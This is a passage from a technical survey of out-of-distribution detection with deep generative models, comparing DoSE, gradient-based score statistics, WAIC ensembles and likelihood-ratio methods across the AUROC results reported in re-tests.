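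This happens with Glow trained on CelebA. A plot of the two terms against each other shows CIFAR-10 images visibly displaced from the portraits, but along the line on which the sum stays constant. Typicality scored only 0.634 on this pair. The model had separated the datasets, but adding the terms hid the separation. Nalisnick and colleagues had instead taken the overlap in likelihoods as a fundamental limitation of the likelihoods that such models produce.

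Their method, the density of states estimator (DoSE), tests several statistics at once. The name comes from statistical physics, where the density of states counts how many configurations of a system share a given value of a property such as energy. DoSE works as follows:

1. Train one generative model, keeping 10% of the training images aside.
2. Compute several statistics for every training image. Glow supplies three: the log-likelihood and its two terms. A VAE supplies five: the reconstruction term, the divergence of the encoder's output from the prior, the entropy of that output, its cross-entropy with the prior, and an estimate of the log-likelihood from 16 sampled codes.
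3. Fit a density to the training values of each statistic. A kernel density estimate (KDE) does this by placing a small bell curve on every training value and averaging the curves.
4. For a new image, compute the same statistics, look up the log-density of each, and add them. A low total means that the image has unusual values.
5. Compare the totals of the training images with those of the images kept aside. A mismatch means that the model has memorised its training data, and the densities will be misleading.
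6. Choose a threshold that rejects an acceptable share of the images kept aside.

Adding log-densities treats the statistics as independent, but one of Glow's three statistics is the sum of the other two. A second version therefore puts the statistics into a vector, rescales it to remove correlations, and fits a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which learns a boundary around the training points.

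A simple inequality helps explain why training for likelihood does not produce the best detector. If p is the true distribution, q is the density used for detection and a batch has s images, then

P(batch is not typical) · ε² ≤ KL(p‖q)² + Var(log q)/s,

where the probability and the variance are over in-distribution data. Maximum-likelihood training makes the first term on the right small but does nothing about the variance. A large batch shrinks the variance term, while for a single image it counts in full. In principle a developer could choose the statistic with the tightest bound. In practice Morningstar and colleagues found that several statistics gave indistinguishable values, so they combined them all.

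The method combines statistics without knowing which ones help, but the noise this can add has little effect on accuracy. On FashionMNIST against MNIST, adding 10,000 random statistics lowered the AUROC by about 0.01. Adding only about 80 statistics on which OOD images always look perfectly ordinary had the same effect.

### The re-test on shared models

Published detection results are hard to compare because each paper trains its own models. Morningstar and colleagues therefore computed every score from the same trained models, VAEs for greyscale images and Glow for colour images. They trained five models per dataset to measure the variation between runs. DoSE's advantage on the hard pairs held for individual models as well as for all five together, so it requires only one trained model.

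| Pair | Model | Likelihood | Typicality | DoSE (KDE) | DoSE (SVM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | Glow | 0.064 | 0.870 | 0.973 | 0.955 |
| CIFAR-10 against CelebA | Glow | 0.914 | 0.848 | 0.976 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | Glow | 0.520 | 0.548 | 0.569 | 0.571 |
| SVHN against CIFAR-10 | Glow | 0.990 | 0.970 | 0.988 | 0.962 |
| CelebA against CIFAR-10 | Glow | 0.404 | 0.634 | 0.861 | 0.949 |
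| FashionMNIST against MNIST | VAE | 0.931 | 0.901 | 0.998 | 0.997 |

On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, DoSE with one Glow also beat WAIC (0.143), which combines five models, and a likelihood ratio (0.064), which uses two. In this comparison, making better use of one model improved detection far more than adding models did.

The FashionMNIST result is less impressive than it looks because plain likelihood already scored 0.931 with this VAE, whose code has only two numbers. With larger codes, the competing methods did substantially worse, but DoSE's results stayed similar. DoSE also hardly improved detection on the near-OOD pair. It scored 0.533 when the OOD inputs were CIFAR-10 test images turned upside down, so its statistics capture little of what a photograph shows.

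The design gives every method the same models, but those models may suit some methods better than others. Morningstar and colleagues trained Glow with a strong penalty on large weights to limit memorisation, as DoSE requires. When Bergamin and colleagues computed the same three statistics with their own Glow, DoSE scored 0.782 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN instead of 0.973. With their VAE, which has three layers of codes, it scored 0.882. On FashionMNIST against MNIST, the original statistics still scored well, at 0.957 with Glow and 0.976 with the VAE. A score of 0.973 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN should therefore not be expected from Glow in general.

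### Adding the gradient

DoSE's statistics depend on the type of model, and PixelCNN++ has neither a code nor a determinant. Bergamin and colleagues wanted a second statistic that any differentiable model can supply, so they took one from classical statistics that uses the gradient of an image's log-likelihood with respect to the model's parameters. This gradient indicates how to change the parameters to make the image more likely. After successful training, the gradients average about zero over the training images. An unfamiliar image should produce a larger gradient than a familiar one.

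C. R. Rao's score statistic, from 1948, measures the strength of the pull as

S = gᵀ I⁻¹ g,

where g is the gradient and I is the Fisher information matrix, the average of g gᵀ over samples from the model. The matrix puts the parameters on a common scale. If one parameter's gradient is usually around 10 and another's around 0.1, a change from 0.1 to 1 in the second hardly affects the plain length of the gradient, but it is a tenfold departure from normal and S gives it the corresponding weight.

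Other classical tests, such as the likelihood-ratio test, require refitting the model to the image under test. Bergamin and colleagues tried approximating the refit with a few training steps for two such tests, but found the updates too unstable. The score statistic needs no refitting, but its full Fisher information matrix has as many rows and columns as the model has parameters, so they kept only the diagonal. They estimated it by averaging the squared gradients over the training images, which requires one extra pass through the training data, with gradients, and storing one number per parameter.

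In the Gaussian example, the two statistics can fail on different inputs. For a model that learns only the mean, the score statistic of a single input is r², its squared distance from the origin. An input at the origin scores zero, which counts as a perfect fit, but the typicality test rejects it. Two inputs whose 784 coordinates are all positive but otherwise Gaussian each lie near radius 28, so both pass the typicality test. But their gradients point in similar directions and add up, so the score statistic for the pair is about 2,570 instead of the usual 1,570, a difference of more than ten standard deviations.

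For single inputs to this toy model, the score statistic adds nothing, because both statistics depend only on r. The evidence for combining them on single images therefore comes from experiments with deep models, whose gradients contain much more information. On FashionMNIST images, the two statistics from a PixelCNN++ had a correlation of −0.014.

Fisher's method combines them. It converts each statistic to a p-value and computes

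X² = −2 (ln p₁ + ln p₂).

If the statistics are independent, X² follows a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom for in-distribution inputs. Two mildly suspicious p-values of 0.06 and 0.04, for instance, give X² ≈ 12.1 and a combined p-value of 0.017. If one p-value is 0.5 and the other is 0.001, the combined p-value is still only 0.004. Unlike a KDE, Fisher's method needs no bell-curve width or other setting, but it assumes that only large values of each statistic are suspicious.

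### Results by architecture

In Bergamin and colleagues' results, single-image AUROCs vary more between models than between methods. RMSProp and Adam are standard training algorithms, and dropout randomly disables parts of a network during training.

| Pair | Model | Typicality | Score statistic | Fisher's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST against MNIST | PixelCNN++, dropout | 0.831 | 0.882 | 0.937 |
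| | PixelCNN++, no dropout | 0.758 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| | Glow, RMSProp | 0.481 | 0.911 | 0.860 |
| | Glow, Adam | 0.699 | 0.875 | 0.884 |
| | VAE | 0.488 | 0.958 | 0.938 |
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | PixelCNN++, own training | 0.646 | 0.641 | 0.683 |
| | PixelCNN++, public version | 0.650 | 0.707 | 0.730 |
| | Glow, RMSProp | 0.865 | 0.794 | 0.868 |
| | Glow, Adam | 0.862 | 0.766 | 0.861 |
| | VAE | 0.868 | 0.734 | 0.860 |

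PixelCNN++ does well on FashionMNIST against MNIST and worst on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, although it fits CIFAR-10 far better than Glow or the VAE. Glow and the VAE show the opposite pattern. With typicality, they score about 0.87 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, but on FashionMNIST against MNIST, two of the three models (two Glows and a VAE) are at chance level. The two FashionMNIST Glows have nearly the same test likelihood, 3.04 and 3.02 bits per dimension, but their typicality scores differ by more than 0.2.

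Fisher's method beats both of the scores it combines in six of the ten rows. In the others it stays close to the better one, except for the Glow trained with RMSProp on FashionMNIST, where a useless typicality score pulls it down by 0.05. Its main advantage is that it avoids very poor results. For example, the plain length of the gradient beats Fisher's method with PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, at about 0.80, but drops to 0.27 when the datasets are swapped, where Fisher's method scores 0.99. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, Fisher's method reached at most 0.59 with any model.

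Testing two images at once helps a good deal. On FashionMNIST against MNIST, the scores for Fisher's method rose from 0.86–0.95 to 0.92–0.99. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, they rose from 0.683 to 0.780 for one PixelCNN++ model and from 0.730 to 0.823 for the other. The gain was slight on the near-OOD pair.

### Gradients layer by layer

Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*, kept the gradient but dropped the likelihood, partly because the likelihood depends on how an image is encoded. They converted 20 CIFAR-10 images from red, green and blue to hue, saturation and value, which loses no information. This changed the images' log-densities by between 0.18 and 1.76 bits per dimension. The gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN in the original 2018 experiment was about 1.07, so changing the colour coding could alter which images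 look out-of-distribution.

The gradient with respect to the parameters does not have this problem. If t = T(x) is the same image in another coding, then

log p(t) = log p(x) − log |det(∂T/∂x)|.

The last term depends on the image but not on the model's parameters, so it vanishes when one differentiates with respect to them.

The full Fisher information matrix is again too large to use. For the Glow model that Dauncey and colleagues tested, which has about 44 million parameters, it would take up about 7,700 terabytes. They computed small blocks of it and found that the diagonal entries were, on average, about five times larger than the others. Gradients also differed in size by orders of magnitude between layers but were similar within a layer. So they treat each layer's matrix as a single number times the identity, which amounts to measuring the length of the gradient separately in each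 layer.

The detector computes the squared gradient length fⱼ for each layer j. On held-out in-distribution images, log fⱼ approximately follows a bell curve, and the method records its mean μⱼ and standard deviation σⱼ. Apart from a constant, the OOD score of a new image is then

Σⱼ (log fⱼ − μⱼ)² / 2σⱼ².

This method is the same as DoSE, except that it uses one statistic per layer and a Gaussian instead of the KDE. The Glow model used here has 1,353 layers, so it gives 1,353 statistics instead of three. The sum treats the layers as independent. This is wrong for neighbouring layers, whose gradient lengths are strongly correlated, but the correlation fades quickly with distance.

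Dauncey and colleagues compared the gradient method with typicality on the same Glow models, using all 20 ordered pairs of five colour datasets: CIFAR-10, SVHN, CelebA, GTSRB (traffic signs) and ImageNet32 (ImageNet shrunk to 32×32 pixels). On single images, the gradient method did better on 17 pairs, and its average AUROC was 0.85, compared with 0.73 for typicality.

| Pair, with Glow | Typicality | Layer-wise gradients |
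|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.860 | 0.875 |
| CIFAR-10 against CelebA | 0.368 | 0.516 |
| CelebA against SVHN | 0.874 | 0.988 |
| CelebA against CIFAR-10 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| GTSRB against SVHN | 0.347 | 0.986 |
| SVHN against CIFAR-10 | 0.983 | 0.966 |
| ImageNet32 against CelebA | 0.286 | 0.300 |

The gains are largest for models trained on a narrow subject such as faces or traffic signs. Models trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet32 still detect photographs of other things poorly, and both methods score far below chance in the last row. Dauncey and colleagues question whether a detector trained on such varied photographs should be expected to reject other natural images. That objection is fair for ImageNet32 against CIFAR-10, whose subjects are not clearly distinct, but less convincing for a CIFAR-10 model that fails to separate faces from animals and vehicles. With batches of five,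 the gradient method did separate them, scoring 0.953, while typicality stayed at 0.474.

The results again depend on the model. On FashionMNIST against MNIST, gradient lengths combined by a one-class SVM scored 0.979 with a PixelCNN but 0.819 with Glow. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the gradient method scored only 0.590 with a VAE that produced poor samples, and typicality beat it with a diffusion model. Dauncey and colleagues do not claim to beat the score statistic of Bergamin and colleagues, whose combined test scored about the same with Glow on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, at 0.86 to 0.87. The gradient method needs less storage because it keeps two numbers per layer instead of one per parameter.

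### Partly trained models

All the methods so far assume a fully trained model. *OOD Detection with Immature Models* (Montazeran and Köthe, 2025) tested that assumption by applying the layer-wise gradient score to Glow models stopped early in training. It used the same five colour datasets and four grey ones, including MNIST and FashionMNIST. In most cases the partly trained models matched or beat the fully trained ones, with AUROCs close to 1 on nearly all pairs.

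They explain this by how the gap between the gradient lengths of in-distribution and OOD images changes during training. When a model is trained on a complex dataset such as ImageNet32, the gap keeps widening, but it is already wide enough for detection early on. With a simpler dataset such as SVHN, the gap shrinks and the gradient lengths can eventually overlap, so further training makes the detector worse.

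This would be surprising for the score statistic, whose theory assumes that training has reached the best parameters and that gradients on familiar data average zero. The layer-wise score does not need those assumptions because it compares each gradient's length with the usual length for the same unfinished model. An unfamiliar image can therefore stand out even if the usual length is large.

Montazeran and Köthe argue that stopping early also reduces the overlap in likelihoods, which would help detectors that use them. Bishop's rule would still fail on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, because SVHN's house numbers had the higher likelihood throughout training in the 2018 experiments. A two-sided test could benefit, since it needs the likelihoods of the two sources to differ, but either can be higher.

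The finding means that counting a detector as one model can overstate the training it requires. A user who wants only a detector, not realistic samples, may be able to stop training well before the generative model is finished. Knowing when to stop is difficult, because models with equal held-out likelihoods can differ greatly in AUROC. Training several models to different lengths to compare them would use up the computation saved by stopping early.

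## Five models combined into one score

DoSE draws several statistics from one model. Training several models also makes it possible to measure how much they disagree about an image. *WAIC, but Why?* (Choi, Jang and Alemi, 2018) treated strong disagreement as a sign that an image is out-of-distribution. The training data should determine a model's likelihoods on familiar images, but its likelihoods on unfamiliar images may depend more on the random values from which training started.

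### Mean minus variance

Their score takes its name from the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion (WAIC):

WAIC(x) = meanₖ[log pₖ(x)] − varianceₖ[log pₖ(x)],

where k runs over the models in the ensemble. A low value marks the image as OOD.

Watanabe introduced the criterion in 2010 to estimate the gap between a model's average log-likelihood on its training data and on new data. In his theory, the models are samples from the Bayesian posterior, the probability distribution over parameter settings given the training data. Choi and colleagues did not have exact posterior samples, so they trained five networks independently from different starting values. They also applied the formula to single images instead of averaging it over a dataset.

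An example with invented log-likelihoods, in nats, shows how disagreement can reverse a ranking:

| Image | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Mean | Variance | WAIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a dog | −7,020 | −7,010 | −7,000 | −6,990 | −6,980 | −7,000 | 200 | −7,200 |
| House number | −5,100 | −4,950 | −5,050 | −4,900 | −5,000 | −5,000 | 5,000 | −10,000 |

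Every model assigns the house number a log-likelihood about 2,000 nats higher than the dog's, so averaging alone cannot correct the ranking. The models' log-likelihoods for the house number have a standard deviation of 71 nats, only 1.4% of the mean. Squaring the standard deviation gives a penalty large enough to put the house number's score below the dog's.

The squaring also makes the score depend on the unit, because the mean is in nats and the variance is in nats squared. In bits per dimension, the means become −3.29 for the dog and −2.35 for the house number, and the larger variance shrinks to 0.001, so the house number ranks higher again.

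WAIC requires only a small disagreement between models to separate SVHN from CIFAR-10. In the original 2018 experiment, Glow's average log-likelihood was about 2,300 nats per image higher on SVHN than on CIFAR-10. If several such models had identical log-likelihoods on CIFAR-10, a standard deviation of 48 nats between them on SVHN would cancel that gap. This is about 0.02 bits per dimension, so minor differences in training could decide whether the method works.

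### The original results

Choi and colleagues used VAEs for greyscale images and Glow for colour images. They trained all five models in each ensemble on the full training set. Each Glow trained for 200,000 steps on one GPU with the default settings of Tensor2Tensor, a software library. The VAEs needed only 5,000 steps.

| Pair | Model | Likelihood, one model | WAIC, five models |
|---|---|---|---|
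| FashionMNIST against MNIST | VAE | 0.423 | 0.766 |
| FashionMNIST against NotMNIST | VAE | 0.920 | 0.987 |
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | Glow | 0.075 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 against CelebA | Glow | 0.756 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 against ImageNet32 | Glow | 0.938 | 0.956 |
| CIFAR-10 against upside-down CIFAR-10 | Glow | 0.506 | 0.504 |

WAIC's most striking result is on SVHN, where it turned an almost complete failure into perfect detection. Its gain on FashionMNIST against MNIST is less impressive. The divergence term of a VAE's likelihood bound, which requires only one model, beat WAIC on that pair with a score of 0.871.

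The VAE also needed adjustment. An early version trained on FashionMNIST did poorly on every OOD dataset, with or without WAIC. Its reconstructions of MNIST digits were barely recognisable, but their pixel error was about the same as for clothes. Choi and colleagues fixed this by cutting the weight of the divergence term to a tenth, which encourages more faithful reconstruction. They discovered the problem from results on OOD data, which a developer may not have.

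On data other than images, the ensemble barely improved detection. A single VAE detected fraud in a set of credit-card transactions with an AUROC of 0.946, compared with 0.947 for WAIC.

Choi and colleagues also built ensembles of generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN trains a generator to produce images and a discriminator to tell them from real ones. Because a GAN provides no likelihood, they used the variance of the discriminators' outputs as the score. This worked far better than a single discriminator but did not beat WAIC.

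### Why it should not work

Choi and colleagues argued that their method, WAIC, should fail on SVHN because their Glow models place the codes of SVHN images closer to the origin than those of CIFAR-10 images. To detect SVHN images, WAIC would have to penalise inputs for being too close to the origin, but in a simple case it does the opposite.

They showed this by fitting ten Gaussians to samples from a standard Gaussian, leaving out part of the data each time. WAIC was highest at the origin and fell steadily with distance, just as the likelihood does. A short calculation explains the result. Suppose model k is a Gaussian with the correct variance, but its mean μₖ misses the true mean of 0 by a random error with variance τ² in each coordinate. Then

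log pₖ(x) = c − |x|²/2 + x·μₖ − |μₖ|²/2.

Across models, the term x·μₖ has variance τ²|x|², and the variance of the last term does not depend on x. Apart from a constant, therefore,

WAIC(x) = −(½ + τ²)|x|².

The models disagree more about points far from the centre, so the variance penalty makes the preference for the centre even stronger.

In the Glow ensemble, however, the distance of an image's code from the origin varied more between models for SVHN and CelebA than for CIFAR-10, and WAIC detected that variation. Choi and colleagues hypothesized that the likelihoods of SVHN images might be very sensitive to a model's starting values and architecture, and called for a better theory. Nalisnick and colleagues noted in their typicality paper that there is no rigorous argument for why WAIC should measure how well an input fits a model.

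### The re-tests

Nalisnick and colleagues also could not reproduce the SVHN result. With five of their own Glow models, the WAIC scores of SVHN images overlapped with those of CIFAR-10 images or were higher, so they left the method out of their main comparison.

*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) used WAIC as a baseline, with five PixelCNN++ models. Morningstar and colleagues also included WAIC in the paper that introduced DoSE. Alemi co-wrote both that paper and the original WAIC paper. The most recent re-test is in *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026), which used flow matching. This method trains a network to move random noise towards images along smooth paths. Running the paths backwards gives each image a code and a likelihood.

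| Pair | Source | Model | Likelihood, one model | WAIC, five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | Choi and colleagues | Glow | 0.075 | 1.00 |
| | Ren and colleagues | PixelCNN++ | 0.095 | 0.146 |
| | Morningstar and colleagues | Glow | 0.064 | 0.143 |
| | Bomatter and colleagues | Flow matching | 0.105 | 0.332 |
| FashionMNIST against MNIST | Choi and colleagues | VAE | 0.423 | 0.766 |
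| | Ren and colleagues | PixelCNN++ | 0.089 | 0.221 |
| | Morningstar and colleagues | VAE | 0.931 | 0.950 |
| SVHN against CIFAR-10 | Morningstar and colleagues | Glow | 0.990 | 0.802 |
| | Bomatter and colleagues | Flow matching | 0.980 | 0.745 |

None of the re-tests comes close to the original result on SVHN. WAIC fails on this pair by either figure in Morningstar and colleagues' paper, 0.06 in the text or 0.143 in the table. The 0.06 is probably a mistake, because it matches the table's figure for single-model likelihood.

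In every re-test, WAIC still detects SVHN better than the single-model likelihood does when the models are trained on CIFAR-10. But when they are trained on SVHN and tested against CIFAR-10, the single-model likelihood is nearly perfect and WAIC is much worse. Across all the dataset pairs that Morningstar and colleagues tested, WAIC had an average rank of 3.06, worse than the single-model likelihood's 2.2.

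The original result on CelebA has not been reproduced consistently either. Morningstar and colleagues measured 0.928 for CIFAR-10 against CelebA, slightly above the 0.914 for likelihood alone. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-based Penalty* (2022) reports 0.504 for WAIC with Glow, and Bomatter and colleagues measured 0.450. How each group shrank the images could explain some of this spread, since resizing alone can change Glow's AUROC on CelebA by 0.4.

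Ren and colleagues also tested genetic sequences, where the task was to detect bacteria from classes discovered after those in the training data. They used recurrent networks that predict each letter of a sequence from the letters before it. One such model scored 0.626, and five combined by WAIC scored 0.628. Combining classifiers helped more. On FashionMNIST against MNIST, averaging the predictions of five classifiers raised the score to 0.839, from 0.734 using the confidence of a single classifier.

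### What could explain the gap

The original paper's single Glow scored 0.075 on SVHN, close to what other groups found. The papers therefore disagree about the variance, and the question is why the original models differed so much more on SVHN than on CIFAR-10.

Nalisnick and colleagues tested two explanations. Choi and colleagues had used the Adam training algorithm, while Nalisnick and colleagues used RMSProp. The original models had also been trained with early stopping based on a validation set. Neither difference affected the result.

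Training length is an unlikely explanation, although nobody has varied it alone in these comparisons. The original Glows were trained for 200,000 steps. WAIC failed with Glows trained for 100,000 steps, but also with flow-matching models trained for 500,000 and PixelCNN++ models trained for 600,000.

The starting values are harder to assess. Morningstar and colleagues and Nalisnick and colleagues both set the last layer of each coupling network to zero, so the coupling steps leave the image unchanged at the start of training. This might make the trained models too similar to each other. But the standard Glow design does the same, so the original models may have started this way too. Ren and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of models matters. Their standard error for WAIC on SVHN was 0.089, compared with 0.003 for a single model's likelihood, and they warn that the WAIC figure may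 be too low.

The architecture and its implementation remain the most plausible candidates. Nalisnick and colleagues adapted OpenAI's Glow code and Morningstar and colleagues built theirs in TensorFlow Probability, so neither group reran the Tensor2Tensor version. The original models may also have been unusual. A flow that uses a standard Gaussian and fits its data well should place the codes of CIFAR-10 images about √3072 ≈ 55.4 from the origin. In the original paper, the average distances for CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA ranged from 42 to 54, and Choi and colleagues called the shortfall for CIFAR-10 disturbing. The Glow in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-based Penalty* placed CIFAR-10 images close to the expected distance. An imperfect fit could have made the original models more varied, but this is untested.

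Bomatter and colleagues plotted the variance across their five models and found that it overlapped heavily for CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They suspect that flow matching gives more stable likelihoods than Glow. Greater stability can't explain the earlier failures with Glow, and it only partly fits their own results. If the five models had agreed almost perfectly, WAIC would have been nearly the same as the average likelihood, but it lowered the AUROC on SVHN against CIFAR-10 from 0.980 to 0.745. The variance must therefore have been large enough to change many rankings. The drop also makes it unlikely that a choice of units had made the variance negligible.

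Their results look more like the effect of noise. In five of their six dataset pairs, WAIC moved the AUROC towards 0.5, whether the likelihood had done well or badly. Part of the noise may come from the small ensemble. A variance estimated from five values is very imprecise (its standard error is about 70% of the true variance if the values are Gaussian), so subtracting it can worsen a good ranking as easily as it improves a bad one.

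### The cost of five models

An ensemble of five takes five times as much computation to train as one model of the same size. For the original Glows, this meant a million training steps per dataset. The models can train in parallel, which saves time but not computation.

Bomatter and colleagues give the clearest figures on computing time. Each of their models took about 20 hours to train on one L40S graphics card, so an ensemble of five takes about 100 hours. Computing likelihoods took about 6 minutes per 1,000 images for one model, or 30 minutes for five. Their main comparison on three datasets took about 100 hours, and adding WAIC took another 400.

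Storage also grows fivefold. At four bytes per parameter, one Glow model with 44 million parameters, the size that Dauncey and colleagues used, would take up about 176 megabytes, and five would take up about 880.

*Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato, 2019) uses stochastic-gradient Markov chain Monte Carlo to sample the decoder's parameters from an approximate posterior. This method adds noise to the training updates and saves the parameters at intervals, so it can supply many decoders without training each from scratch. Scoring an image with several decoders still takes extra computation.

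DoSE kept its advantage over competing methods with one model instead of five, and the 2026 re-test also supports using better statistics rather than more models. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, a single flow-matching model scored 0.790 with the typicality test and 0.802 with DoSE, while WAIC scored 0.332 with five models. Bomatter and colleagues' own detector, Signal in the Noise, scored 0.946 with the same single model. It checks whether the 3,072 values in an image's code look like independent draws from a standard Gaussian. One test compares their distribution with a bell curve, and another looks for regular patterns among them. The detector does not need the likelihood, but it sometimes flags CIFAR-10 photographs with large plain backgrounds, and it scored only 0.671 on CelebA.

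## Two models compared by a likelihood ratio

Unlike the five models in a WAIC ensemble, which differ only by chance, the two models in a likelihood ratio differ by design. One learns the in-distribution data, and the other, the base model, learns mainly what those data share with other inputs. The score is the difference between their log-likelihoods, so anything both models have learned equally well cancels.

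Ren and colleagues proposed the method after noticing that simple properties of an input strongly affect its likelihood. The log-likelihood from their PixelCNN++ trained on FashionMNIST had a correlation of 0.85 with the share of black pixels in an image. The clothes with the highest likelihood were mostly sandals and the digits with the highest likelihood were mostly ones, which leave much of the image empty. Similarly, the log-likelihood of genetic sequences depended heavily on GC-content, the percentage of letters that are G or C, so a sequence from an unknown bacterium could get a high likelihood just because of its GC-content.

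### Cancelling the background

The derivation assigns each position in the input x either to a background part x_B or to a semantic part x_S, such as the garment in a photograph. It treats the two parts as independent, so that

p(x) = p(x_B) · p(x_S).

With p_θ for the in-distribution model and p_θ₀ for the base model, the log-likelihood ratio is

LLR(x) = log p_θ(x) − log p_θ₀(x)
= [log p_θ(x_B) − log p_θ₀(x_B)] + [log p_θ(x_S) − log p_θ₀(x_S)].

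Ren and colleagues assume that both models describe the background equally well, which makes the first bracket roughly zero. They also assume that the in-distribution model concentrates its probability more sharply than the base model on the semantic patterns of its training data, which makes the second bracket large for familiar objects. A small ratio therefore marks an input as OOD.

An example with invented log-likelihoods, in nats, shows the effect for models of FashionMNIST:

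| Image | In-distribution model: background + object | Base model: background + object | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ankle boot | −200 − 1,400 = −1,600 | −210 − 1,700 = −1,910 | 310 |
| Digit | −150 − 750 = −900 | −155 − 760 = −915 | 15 |

Although the digit's log-likelihood is 700 nats higher, the boot has the higher ratio. The detector needs only each model's total log-likelihood for the image, so nobody has to mark which pixels are background. With autoregressive models, one can also subtract the log-likelihoods pixel by pixel. When Ren and colleagues plotted the results, background pixels dominated the likelihood, while the garments and digits dominated the ratio.

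The best test for a known OOD source is a ratio of the same form, with that source's density in place of the base model's. Choosing a base model therefore amounts to guessing what OOD inputs look like. The detector should work well when the guess is close but may fail otherwise.

### Training and tuning the base model

Ren and colleagues train their base model on damaged copies of the in-distribution data. For images, they replace each pixel with a random value from 0 to 255 with probability μ, the mutation rate. For DNA, they substitute random letters. The damage should destroy shapes but largely preserve overall statistics, such as the amount of black. The first assumption can hold only approximately, because a model trained on such images has to assign some probability to random values at every pixel, including those in the background.

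The base model has the same architecture as the in-distribution model. An optional L2 penalty, with strength λ, discourages large weights, which keeps the base model from memorising detail. Ren and colleagues chose the method's two hyperparameters, μ and λ, using OOD data from sources other than the test source. They used NotMNIST letters for FashionMNIST against MNIST, and grey versions of CIFAR-10 photographs for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. For DNA they used bacterial classes discovered between 2011 and 2016, and tested on classes discovered later. The best values for FashionMNIST in most of ten runs were μ = 0.3 and λ = 100, while the best μ for CIFAR-10 was 0.1.

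They also tried tuning without real OOD data, by mutating 2% of the pixels in FashionMNIST images and treating the results as OOD. This led them to choose μ = 0.1 and λ = 100, which scored 0.958 on MNIST digits, and they concluded that the hyperparameters are easy to tune. But in their own tuning grid for one run on NotMNIST, which contains letters, the AUROC ranged from 0.358 to 0.798 depending on μ and λ. The setting they had chosen using simulated data scored 0.414, which is worse than random.

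### Results with PixelCNN++ and on DNA

The image models were PixelCNN++, and the DNA models were recurrent networks, as in their WAIC test.

| Test | Likelihood | Ratio, μ tuned | Ratio, μ and λ tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST against MNIST | 0.089 | 0.973 | 0.994 |
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.095 | 0.931 | 0.930 |
| Known against new bacteria | 0.626 | 0.732 | 0.755 |

Later papers, including the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, list 0.997 and 0.912 for the two image pairs, which do not match these tables.

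Adding the second model turns two near-total failures into good detectors, but the result on SVHN is less stable than with the likelihood alone. Its standard error over ten runs was about 0.03 to 0.04, compared with 0.003 for the likelihood. Input preparation may also matter. When Ren and colleagues rescaled FashionMNIST pixels to between −1 and 1 and trained for longer, the score on MNIST was 0.936.

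The DNA test is closer to a practical problem. The detector reads 250-letter fragments from ten known bacterial classes and has to flag fragments from 60 classes that biologists discovered after 2016. Its AUROC was 0.755, compared with 0.697 for the best alternative in the paper. Detection was easier for classes genetically further from the known ones.

On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, an ensemble of five ordinary classifiers scored 0.937, about the same as the ratio, but needed class labels. A classifier trained to tell original images from mutated ones, which in theory estimates the same ratio, scored only 0.508. Ren and colleagues suggest that such a classifier learns to detect the mutations and that this does not carry over to other OOD inputs.

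### Re-tests with VAEs and Glow

Morningstar and colleagues re-tested the ratio in their comparison of methods on shared models. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021) also re-tested it in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*. Neither group used PixelCNN++.

| Pair | Source | Model | Likelihood | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST against MNIST | Ren and colleagues | PixelCNN++ | 0.089 | 0.994 |
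| | Morningstar and colleagues | VAE | 0.931 | 0.503 |
| | Choi, Yoon and colleagues | VAE | 0.161 | 0.844 |
| | Choi, Yoon and colleagues | Glow | – | 0.850 |
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | Ren and colleagues | PixelCNN++ | 0.095 | 0.930 |
| | Morningstar and colleagues | Glow | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| | Choi, Yoon and colleagues | VAE | 0.081 | 0.050 |
| | Choi, Yoon and colleagues | Glow | – | 0.479 |

In the first re-test, the ratio ranked last of all the methods on average. With the VAE, the likelihood detected MNIST digits well, but the ratio did no better than guessing. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the ratio and the likelihood had the same AUROCs to three decimals for SVHN, CelebA and CIFAR-100. That would happen if the base model gave nearly the same log-likelihood to every image, since subtracting it would then leave the ranking unchanged, but Morningstar and colleagues do not report whether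 it did. With Glow trained on SVHN and tested against CIFAR-10, where the likelihood already worked well, the ratio lowered the AUROC from 0.990 to 0.819. Ren and colleagues had not tested that direction.

Morningstar and colleagues caution that a VAE may not split its likelihood into background and semantic parts the way an autoregressive model does, and they speculate that the ratio would do better with a different model. They also fixed the mutation rate at 0.15, half the value Ren and colleagues usually chose for FashionMNIST, instead of tuning it.

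In the second re-test, Choi, Yoon and colleagues picked the settings with the highest AUROC on MNIST. This favoured the method, because their FashionMNIST figures come from a detector tuned on the same dataset it was tested on. The ratio still failed on SVHN with both models, so lack of tuning can't explain the result. The original PixelCNN++ results therefore stand, but they do not carry over to VAEs and flows.

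### No perturbation suits every dataset

Choi, Yoon and colleagues also asked whether another kind of damage would make a better base model. They compared a VAE trained on CIFAR-10 with base VAEs trained on images damaged in four ways. One method mutated 20% of the pixels, and another applied a Gaussian blur. The other two blurred images by discarding weak frequencies (the discrete cosine transform, DCT) or minor components of the pixel matrix (singular value decomposition, SVD). They also made the CelebA portraits darker and brighter.

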